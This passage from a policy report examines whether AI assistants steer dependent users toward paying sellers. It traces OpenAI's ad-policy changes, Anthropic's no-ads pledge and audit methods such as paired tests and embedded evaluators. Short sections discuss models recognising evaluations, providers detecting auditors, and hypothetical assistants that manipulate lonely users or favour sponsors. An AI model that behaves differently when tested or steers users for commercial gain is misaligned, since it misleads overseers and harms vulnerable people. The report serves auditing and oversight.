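| 1.3, July | New rules for advertisers; eligible health and financial categories and markets listed | More detail, including regulated products that January's post had not discussed |
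| 1.4, August | Position on housing and job ads clarified | January's post did not cover these |
| 1.5, August | Legal services allowed to advertise in the United States | Opens another regulated field |
| 1.6, September | OpenAI may decline ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position | States a power to protect its own business |
| 1.7, November | More detail on placement and advertiser rules | More specific about vulnerable users |

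The April change moved furthest from the original limits. OpenAI called it a "more precise approach", and the case for it is reasonable, since someone comparing dentists may welcome an ad for one. Advertisers were slow to use the new permission. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* quotes an agency executive who said financial clients were "curious with a big dose of caution". By July, ads appeared on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts in a test described by Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). That figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the category covered commercial queries and the testers did not publish their prompts.

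Search Engine Journal also noticed that OpenAI had not corrected its launch post of 9 February. The company updated that post in March, May and August to announce new countries, but left in the old sentence about regulated topics. A daughter who read it before setting up ChatGPT for her mother would have expected a wider exclusion than the one that applied.

OpenAI also made changes outside its ad policies. In October, *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ads were being extended to the wait while ChatGPT makes a picture, with safeguards to judge whether the conversation is emotionally vulnerable. In February OpenAI had written that it would show the most relevant ad first, but its help page now lists advertisers' bids and expected "outcomes" alongside relevance as grounds for choosing ads. *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers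 send purchase data* (PPC Land, 2026) describes a new American privacy policy, dated 30 April, under which OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with marketing partners for ad targeting elsewhere. This doesn't mean that advertisers can read conversations, but January's short promise about privacy would not have led most people to expect this exchange of data.

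OpenAI has kept all five principles. It still separates ads from answers, labels the ads, keeps chats from advertisers, excludes under-18s and political topics from advertising, and offers plans without ads. Its promise of a way to avoid ads is now more generous, since the help page includes the free option with lower limits as well as the paid plans. The February post named three things that "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users.

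As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has kept its central promise, but it has widened where ads appear and who may buy them. It said from the start that it would refine how ads show up, and it described the original exclusions as limits on a test. But these limits mattered most to people in difficulty, and OpenAI revised its rules seven times in about eight months without needing anyone's permission. The November list may protect a lonely user better than January's did, but OpenAI could shorten it just as easily.

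In March OpenAI justified expanding the test partly by reporting that ads didn't affect its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These are sensible checks, but the results would also look good if many users failed to recognise the ads, so they can't show that a dependent user is safe.

### Anthropic's refusal to carry ads

Anthropic promises in *Claude is a space to think* that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, and that the answers won't contain product placements users did not ask for. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for keeping people in the chat, and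 Anthropic expects advertising incentives to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

OpenAI's first year of ads supports part of that prediction. The range of topics and advertisers widened within months, but OpenAI has not publicly abandoned the separation between ads and answers.

Anthropic had not changed its position by the autumn. According to Rijo, the registration statement for its stock market launch, filed on 26 October, reports income from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and shows no advertising plan or sponsored answers. Giving up ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and has fewer consumers to show ads to. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT.

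The statement is also a voluntary promise. Anthropic writes that it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach, which commits it to explaining a change but not to staying free of ads. Anthropic also wants Claude to buy and book things for people, and says that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate such dealings. But the statement doesn't expressly rule out a shop paying a commission on a purchase the user initiated. Anthropic does say that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer, and that it would like to preserve this.

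Rijo points out that Google and Amazon, which both sell advertising, hold stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. That doesn't show that Claude favours their products. But a promise to carry no ads wouldn't rule out steering users towards products sold by a shareholder such as Amazon, so a full commitment would have to cover investors and suppliers too.

### What a subscription still rewards

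A company funded by subscriptions gains when its customers can't leave. If 5% of customers cancel each month, the average customer stays 20 months and pays $160 at $8 a month. If dependence cuts the rate to 1%, the average rises to 100 months and $800. The company gains $640 per customer without selling advertising or recommending products.

A flat monthly fee does not reward long conversations, however. Each reply uses computing power that the provider pays for, so its most profitable customer is someone who rarely uses the assistant but would be afraid to cancel it. Under metered pricing, the provider earns more when people use the assistant more. A plan with usage limits combines the two incentives, since a heavy user who keeps reaching the limit may pay for an upgrade. Someone who talks to the assistant every evening because he is lonely would reach the limit often.

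The provider can also raise the price for people who find it hard to switch to another assistant. A binding commitment could limit increases for existing customers and require the provider to charge new and existing customers the same price. Another could pause billing after a month without use, which would help a woman who has moved into a nursing home and forgotten the subscription. Both would cost the provider money, which it would probably recover by charging everyone a little more. Neither would stop the provider from making the assistant slightly worse at encouraging independence. To prevent that, the provider would have to keep renewal figures away from the people who train the model and let outsiders verify that it does so.

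### The price of getting caught

The size of the penalty needed to prevent steering depends on how much the provider earns and how likely it is to be caught. If *G* is the yearly gain and *p* the chance of being caught in any year, steering loses money on average only when the penalty *F* satisfies

*F* > *G* / *p*

Steering a million users like the widow would earn the provider $135 million a year. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $1.35 billion if the chance of detection is 10%, $13.5 billion if it is 1%, and $270 million if it is 50%. With a 10% chance of detection each year, a provider would steer for an average of ten years before being caught, earning $1.35 billion. If a court then took back only the latest year's profit, the provider would keep the rest.

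Regulators can impose penalties of this size on the largest companies. The sum is about 4% of the revenue OpenAI expects in 2026, and it is below the maximum fines under the EU's AI Act and Britain's consumer law. Amazon paid more to settle the Prime case. A small provider is harder to deter. If the company with the million widows had a turnover of $500 million, a British fine of 10% would be $50 million, less than half of one year's gain. The fine alone would not deter the company even if detection were certain.

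The formula leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would make steering less attractive. It also assumes the company is a single, patient decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may leave long before an investigation begins, so the threat of a fine in year ten might not affect her decisions. A right to reclaim bonuses would help with that.

Structural commitments reduce *G*. A provider that takes no commissions gains nothing from recommending the $108 item. It might still break its promise and take money secretly, but an investigator could look for the payments in its accounts, and those are much easier to find than a small bias spread over 90 million purchases a year.

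### Making a promise binding

A promise binds a company when somebody else can enforce it and the company can't withdraw it alone.

| Legal form | Who can enforce it | How the provider could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the user | The user | Change the terms; require private arbitration |
| Contract with a large buyer | The council, insurer or care home that pays | Wait until the contract ends |
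| Company charter | Shareholders | Win a vote to amend the charter |
| Consent order | The regulator, through the courts | Wait for it to expire, or seek a change |
| Licence condition | The licensing authority | Lobby for weaker conditions |

OpenAI's *Advertising terms* already require agencies that bring in advertisers to verify that each one legally exists, has any licence it needs and is not under sanctions. The agency owes these duties to OpenAI, and the terms give the widow no claim against either. A contract that protected her would state that the provider takes no payment from sellers, set a sum it owes her for each breach, and stop it from changing the clause without her real agreement. She can't negotiate such terms, but a care home buying the assistant for 500 residents might be able to.

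Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual charter, the founding document that governs a company's powers and directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. After the launch, a company that the co-founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

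That structure may protect unprofitable decisions better than an ordinary charter. But a duty to balance interests doesn't ban ads or commissions, and directors could argue, as OpenAI does, that advertising serves humanity by funding free access. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together have enough votes to overrule the trust. To bind itself more firmly, a provider could ban payments from sellers in its charter and give an independent foundation a veto over any change. Investors would bear much of the cost, because a company that can never sell ads would be worth less.

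Consent orders, in which a company settles a case by accepting terms that a court or agency can enforce, have a stronger record. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012. When the agency later accused it of breaking the order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, far more than the FTC could normally obtain for a first offence. Such orders usually last 20 years. But the regulator must first find something wrong, so an order protects later users better than earlier ones.

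A regulator could require a licence before a company manages purchases for other people, and grant it only if the company takes no commissions, keeps its records open to inspection and gives users a workable way to leave. Small and non-profit providers would find the paperwork hardest to afford, which could leave the market to the companies with the strongest conflicts of interest. No general licence for AI assistants exists yet in the United States, the European Union or Britain. A public body that pays for assistants could impose the same conditions without a licence and stop paying any provider that broke them, much as Medicare and Medicaid set rules for the nursing homes they pay.

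## How could an outsider verify that the provider keeps them?

A provider that promises not to steer its users is making a claim about millions of private conversations. To check this, an outsider has to establish that payments do not change what the assistant does, and that dependent users do no worse than other people. A provider could pass one of these tests and fail the other. If payments led the assistant to steer everyone equally, it would fail only the first test, because it would treat the hypothetical widow no worse than an accountant. Even if payments had no effect, the assistant might order her groceries twice because nobody designed it for people who forget.

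### How a paired test works

In a paired test, an auditor sends the assistant matched requests that differ in one feature and compares the answers. For the widow's washing powder, it could go like this:

1. The auditor picks two sellers, A and B, whose products are equivalent, and records their prices and delivery times.
2. For each trial, a random draw decides whether A pays the provider a commission or nobody does.
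3. The auditor sends the same request, word for word, from a new account. Trials with and without the payment alternate, because prices and stock change during the day.
4. The auditor records which product the assistant recommends or buys, what it costs, and whether the assistant mentions the payment.
5. The auditor compares how often the assistant picks A when A pays with how often it picks A when nobody does.
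6. The auditor repeats the test with simulated users who show signs of isolation or memory loss.

The random draw matters because sellers who choose to pay may also have better-known products, which an assistant might recommend more often even without payment. Wu and colleagues could draw their sponsors at random because they wrote the assistant's instructions. An outside auditor can't choose who pays OpenAI or Amazon, but could recruit small sellers who agree to switch their sponsorship on and off on randomly chosen days. That tests the real product, but only for a few goods, and the sellers have to pay for the sponsorship. Alternatively, the provider could supply a test copy of the assistant in which the auditor sets the payments, though the auditor must then trust that the copy matches what customers use.

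In the sixth step, a simulated user might ask the same question twice, forget last week's order, or mention having nobody to ask. The comparison user makes the same shopping request, with remarks of similar length that suggest nothing about health or isolation. The auditor should vary isolation and memory loss separately, since an assistant might respond to only one of them. People with dementia and their carers could check the scripts, because a caricature of confusion would reveal little about how the assistant treats real people.

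### How many trials an auditor needs

Assistants give varying answers to the same question, so a handful of trials proves little. If *p*₁ is the share of trials in which the assistant picks seller A without payment and *p*₂ the share with it, the number of trials needed in each arm of the test is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The table applies the formula to the widow's case, using the earlier figures for her loss and the provider's gain.

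| Rise in A's share | Trials per arm | The widow's yearly loss | Provider's yearly gain from a million such users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | about 40 | $216 | $135 million |
| 20% to 25% | about 1,090 | $36 | $22.5 million |
| 20% to 22% | about 6,500 | $14.40 | $9 million |

An outsider could therefore detect steering as heavy as the widow experienced with an afternoon of testing. A provider that feared a test could steer much less and still keep several million dollars a year, and an auditor would then have to run thousands of trials to detect the steering.

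An auditor needs more trials to find out whether the assistant steers impaired users harder than others. Suppose payment raises A's share from 20% to 25% for ordinary users and from 20% to 30% for users who seem forgetful. The auditor must then compare four arms of about 2,250 trials each, or 9,000 in all, compared with fewer than 2,200 for the simple test.

These numbers assume that every trial is independent, which isn't true if the auditor sends many requests from one account with a long history. The auditor must then multiply the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of requests per account and ρ measures how similar the answers to one account are. With 20 requests per account and a ρ of 0.05, the auditor needs about 2,130 trials instead of 1,090. This may be one reason why the audit of ChatGPT's ads by Friedler and colleagues, which used only 91 accounts, could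 not determine whether race mattered.

A provider may also misuse a test that finds nothing. If an auditor runs 1,090 trials per arm and the assistant picks A in exactly 20% of both, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. A 3% steering rate would fit that result and would earn $13.5 million a year from a million users like the widow. The auditor should report the largest effect the test could not rule out, not just that the difference was "not significant". The auditor should also announce the main comparison beforehand, because anyone who checks 20 kinds of product at the 5% level can expect about one false alarm.

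### Mystery shoppers and financial advisers

Economists have used a similar method to test human financial advisers. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors, posing as clients with savings, to nearly 300 meetings with advisers in the Boston area. Some actors said they invested in whatever had recently done well, a mistake that suits advisers because they can earn fees from frequent changes. Others said they held a large amount of their employer's stock, and others said they held a diversified set of low-fee index funds, which leave an adviser little to earn.

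An adviser who cared only about the client would have corrected the client's mistakes and left a low-fee, diversified portfolio of index funds alone. The advisers did little to correct mistakes and often encouraged those that earned them money. They supported chasing returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already held such a portfolio.

The study is a good precedent because it found bias by comparing clients who differed in a controlled way. A single meeting would not have proved bias, since an adviser can always defend one recommendation. But the researchers varied the clients' portfolios and not the advisers' pay, so they had to infer the effect of the fees from the pattern of advice. An auditor who can switch a seller's payment on and off has stronger evidence. The auditor can also ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, which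 would be impractical with a human adviser.

Schoar later told Congress that these conflicts can get worse when many customers know little about finance, because honest advisers then struggle to compete with those who exaggerate. Published test results could help an honest assistant compete by giving customers' relatives a reason to choose it.

### Why outside tests are not enough

The actors in Boston were all new clients, and most test accounts also lack a history with the provider. An assistant that has served the widow for three years knows what she buys, when she gets tired and which suggestions she accepts. A provider that personalises its rankings may treat her differently from a new account. Auditors can build histories for their simulated users, but a realistic one takes years, and a rushed one may not resemble any real customer's. Real users can also donate copies of their conversations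 to researchers. However, the people whose records would be most useful are the least able to give valid consent, and a user who can export her data is probably not typical of dependent users.

A second problem is that the assistant can change during or after an audit. A company can rewrite its system prompt overnight and replace the model every few months. An auditor who runs 50 trials a day in each arm needs about 22 days to reach 1,090 trials, and a change on day ten would mix results from two different assistants. Wu and colleagues recommend testing current and future models individually. By the same logic, a certificate should name the version it covers and lapse when the provider changes anything that affects recommendations.

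Some models also recognise when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR's concern was about sabotage, and it doesn't show that a model would recommend a cheaper flight when it suspected an audit. But a model could also recognise a paired test if the invented shoppers all write in the same tidy way.

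A provider could also deliberately identify testers without using the model. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers had found higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. An AI provider could look for new accounts, repeated wording or shared payment cards, and switch off commissions for those users. It could also ban automated accounts in its terms of service and close them.

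Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. That claim is about models that escape human control, but it applies to shopping too. An outsider who gets a poor recommendation can't tell whether it came from the model, the ranking software or a contract with a shop, so they can't tell the provider what to fix.

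### What the provider's records can reveal

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments matched to recommendations | Sellers who rise in the ranking when they start to pay | Payments through other companies; the provider's own goods |
| Outcomes for different groups of users | Dependent users who pay more, whatever the cause | Steering that affects everybody equally |
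| Training objectives and experiments | A decision to reward renewals or sponsored sales | Decisions that nobody wrote down; habits the model picked up by accident |
| Incident reports | Large losses and unauthorised purchases | Small losses that nobody notices |
| Whistleblowers | Secret deals, false records, motives | Harm that employees don't recognise or are afraid to report |

For the first of these, the provider needs to record the offers that the software found, their prices, any payment attached to each, the order in which the model received them, the final choice and the version of the software. An auditor can then see the $100 packet that the widow's assistant passed over, which wouldn't appear in a list of sales.

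With so many purchases, the auditor can detect much smaller effects than a mystery shopper could. Given 100,000 purchases before a seller begins to pay and 100,000 afterwards, the auditor could detect a rise from 20% to about 20.5%. The rise might have an innocent explanation, such as a price cut in the same week. To rule that out, the auditor can replay saved requests on the same version of the assistant, with the same offers and prices but with the payments moved from one seller to another. Because this paired test uses real requests, the assistant is unlikely to recognise it as a test. But it works only if the provider keeps old versions and lets the auditor run them.

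The auditor also has to check that the list of payments is complete. An accountant can compare it with the provider's bank records and with the books of a sample of sellers, where a hidden commission may appear as an expense. These records might not show payments made in data or through a sister company. If the assistant favors the provider's own goods, there is no payment to find, so the auditor would have to look at how often it chooses those goods over cheaper equivalents.

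### Measuring who does worse

To address the second thing an auditor has to establish, the provider could report outcome statistics, such as how much users pay above the cheapest equivalent item, how often they order something twice, and how many requests it takes them to cancel.

An assistant's provider usually doesn't know which users are vulnerable, and misclassifying them can hide how much more they lose than other users. In the earlier example, 2% of a million users have a serious impairment, and a detector classifies nine in ten people correctly. Suppose that steering costs each impaired user $216 a year and everyone else $72. Most people the detector flags are not impaired, so the flagged group loses only about $94 on average, while the rest lose about $72. The provider would report a gap of about $22 when the real gap is $144.

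A better source is a panel of volunteers who have agreed, with support where they need it, to let researchers link their purchases to an independent assessment of their memory and social contact. The panel would include relatively few people who live entirely alone, because someone usually has to suggest joining. Older people might also pay more because they prefer familiar brands, so a gap in spending is a reason to investigate, not proof of steering. If the gap disappears when the auditor removes the payments in a replay, the payments probably caused it.

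### Decisions, incidents and employees

Records of training and product experiments matter most for companion apps, where no seller pays anyone. Companies routinely give two groups of users different versions of a product and keep whichever does better. The records of these trials should show how the company defined "better". If a company tested a chatbot that pleaded with people to stay, saw both renewals and complaints rise, and released it anyway, the auditor has evidence that it chose to accept the complaints. However, executives who expect an audit may stop writing down their reasons.

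Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make developers and deployers report harmful incidents involving consumer agents to the FTC, with shorter deadlines for more serious ones. Reports would cover unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from a user's instructions. One of their examples is an agent that books an expensive partner hotel. The FTC could then see incidents across many companies, but only those that providers notice. It would learn more if providers also had to report patterns they found in their own statistics.

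They also propose digital credentials that would show a shop which company controls an agent and what its user has authorised it to do. Agents now typically log in as the user, so the shop can't tell the agent from the user, and no record links a harmful purchase to the company responsible. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make registration under Senator Warner's bill conditional on meeting a standard for these credentials. An auditor could then check the provider's purchase records against the shops' records.

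Employees may know about a deal that never reached the accounts. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's rules for staff who report problems the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI and more than 35 other signatories want every such company to publish its policy so that current and future staff can read it. But American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and steering customers may be legal if it is labelled. An engineer who reports that a new ranking formula overcharges confused customers therefore takes a greater risk than one who reports a hidden commission.

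### Studying logs without exposing users

For most checks of whether payments affect purchases, an auditor needs only the offers, prices, payments and final choice, along with the widow's age band and a random number in place of her name. The auditor doesn't need to read a record of everything she has said to her assistant, which would be valuable to a thief and embarrassing if a stranger saw it.

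The data can also stay on the provider's computers. The auditor writes a query, and the provider's system runs it and returns only totals. Totals for a small group can still reveal something about a person, so the system should refuse to report on very small groups and add a little random noise to the other totals. In differential privacy, the noise added to a count of users has a typical size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the count will usually be wrong by about ten. That makes no practical difference to a count of 27,000 overcharged users, but it intentionally makes a count of 12 nearly useless. Each query reveals a little more, so the auditor gets a limited number.

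Conversations do matter in some investigations, such as one into whether a chatbot pressures a lonely man to stay. The auditor could then read transcripts from volunteers or use invented users.

A provider that controls the computers might also alter the records before an audit. To make such changes detectable, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each day, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone edited a single entry. The auditor later recalculates the fingerprint. If it matches the published one, nobody has changed the log since, but the log may have been inaccurate to begin with, so the auditor still needs to compare a sample of entries with shops' receipts.

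### Outsiders already working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, two of the largest AI developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

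METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows that power in practice. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. A provider could make a similar argument about commission rates and ranking formulas, which are commercial secrets and also the main evidence of steering.

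OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors and limits their work to alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research has the longest published timetable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

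Transluce, a non-profit research group, has the assignment that comes closest to checking for steering. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce might notice if those tests overlooked a model that praised one product and subtly disparaged the others. But the review assesses the quality of the tests, and the announced plan doesn't include advertising contracts, product rankings or what older users pay.

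NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well. He quotes Apollo's summary of its conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

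That last rule could be a serious obstacle to an audit of steering. If an engineer mentioned that the ranking software favours products with higher margins, the auditor would have to find the code or the contract before publishing the claim. But OpenAI's assessors can receive source code, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records, depending on the task. An auditor of commercial influence would need much the same access, plus the company's accounts. The arrangements could be extended to steering, but someone would have to request it and the companies would have to agree.

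### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 already requires independent audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for one at least once a year after the European Commission designates them. The auditor checks whether the company labels its advertisements, explains the main factors behind its recommendations, avoids manipulative design, and assesses and reduces wider risks, including risks to consumer protection. The company must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

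This addresses commercial steering more directly than the pilots do, but it mostly checks procedures. An auditor could find that a shop labels its ads correctly and explains that payment is one factor in its ranking, even though the widow still overpays on 27 purchases a year. The Act doesn't require a paired test or a comparison of what different groups pay, but it lets approved researchers request internal data from designated companies to study the wider risks. A university team could use this power to compare the prices older and younger customers pay.

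These rules cover some assistants more fully than others. The Commission has designated Amazon's shop, so an audit could extend to a shopping assistant within it. A stand-alone assistant is covered only to the extent that it works as a platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the threshold for designation, but designating the search function might not cover the assistant's other functions.

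| Arrangement | What it examines | Does it cover commercial steering? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from advanced models, beginning with AI's effect on AI research | Not in the published work |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | No; Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest |
| Digital Services Act audits | Legal duties of the largest platforms and search engines | Partly, through rules on ads, recommendations and consumer risks |

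### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor whose income depends on the provider has a conflict of interest much like the one it is investigating. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company, and also address financial and operational dependence. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work, and that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A consulting firm also sells other services to businesses, so it has more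 to lose if it angers a client.

An evaluator can depend on an AI company without charging it a fee. METR states that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units used to meter usage, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might lose that access and be unable to write the next one. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are sensible precautions when an assessor might later join the company or be bought by it.

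Under the Digital Services Act, the company still pays its auditor, but the Act restricts the relationship between them. An auditor may not have sold the company related services in the previous year, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The company still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be chosen again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that stronger separation between auditors and the companies they audit can work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors under the usual system often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of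 their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the central fund achieved alone.

A similar fund for AI assistants need not cost much. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue of $3 billion would raise $3 million a year. Independent auditors would also need technical skill, because one who can't read ranking code would be easy to mislead. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

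### A minimum scheme for the widow's assistant

No existing arrangement would verify a promise not to steer the widow, but one could be put together from methods that already work elsewhere:

1. The provider publishes a promise specific enough to test, for example that neither it nor any related company takes anything of value from sellers in connection with users' purchases.
2. It keeps a complete list of what it receives from sellers. Every quarter an accountant compares the list with bank records and with the books of a sample of sellers.
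3. It records the offers, prices, payments and choice behind each purchase, and publishes a daily fingerprint of the log. The widow, and anyone she has chosen to help her, can see her own entries.
4. An auditor replays saved requests every month and after each major update, with about 6,300 trials per arm. If payments have no effect, that is usually enough to rule out a rise of more than 2 percentage points. Other testers pose as customers without warning, some of them with signs of memory loss or isolation.
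5. Once a year the auditor compares what a volunteer panel of dependent users and other customers pay, and reads the records of training objectives and product experiments.
6. A regulator or independent fund chooses and pays the auditor. The provider may redact personal details and technical secrets, but not the size of the tests, the rates they found or the amounts that users overpaid.

If the provider takes no commissions, the auditor has no payments to move between sellers in the fourth step. The auditor can instead swap the sellers' names in the replays to see whether the assistant favors the provider's own brand or a company that has invested in the provider.

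The scheme also needs a consequence that doesn't depend on the widow taking action. When the auditor finds that payments have changed her assistant's choices, the provider should automatically refund the difference between what she paid and what she would have paid, based on the offers in the log. In her case, the refund would be larger than the provider's gain.
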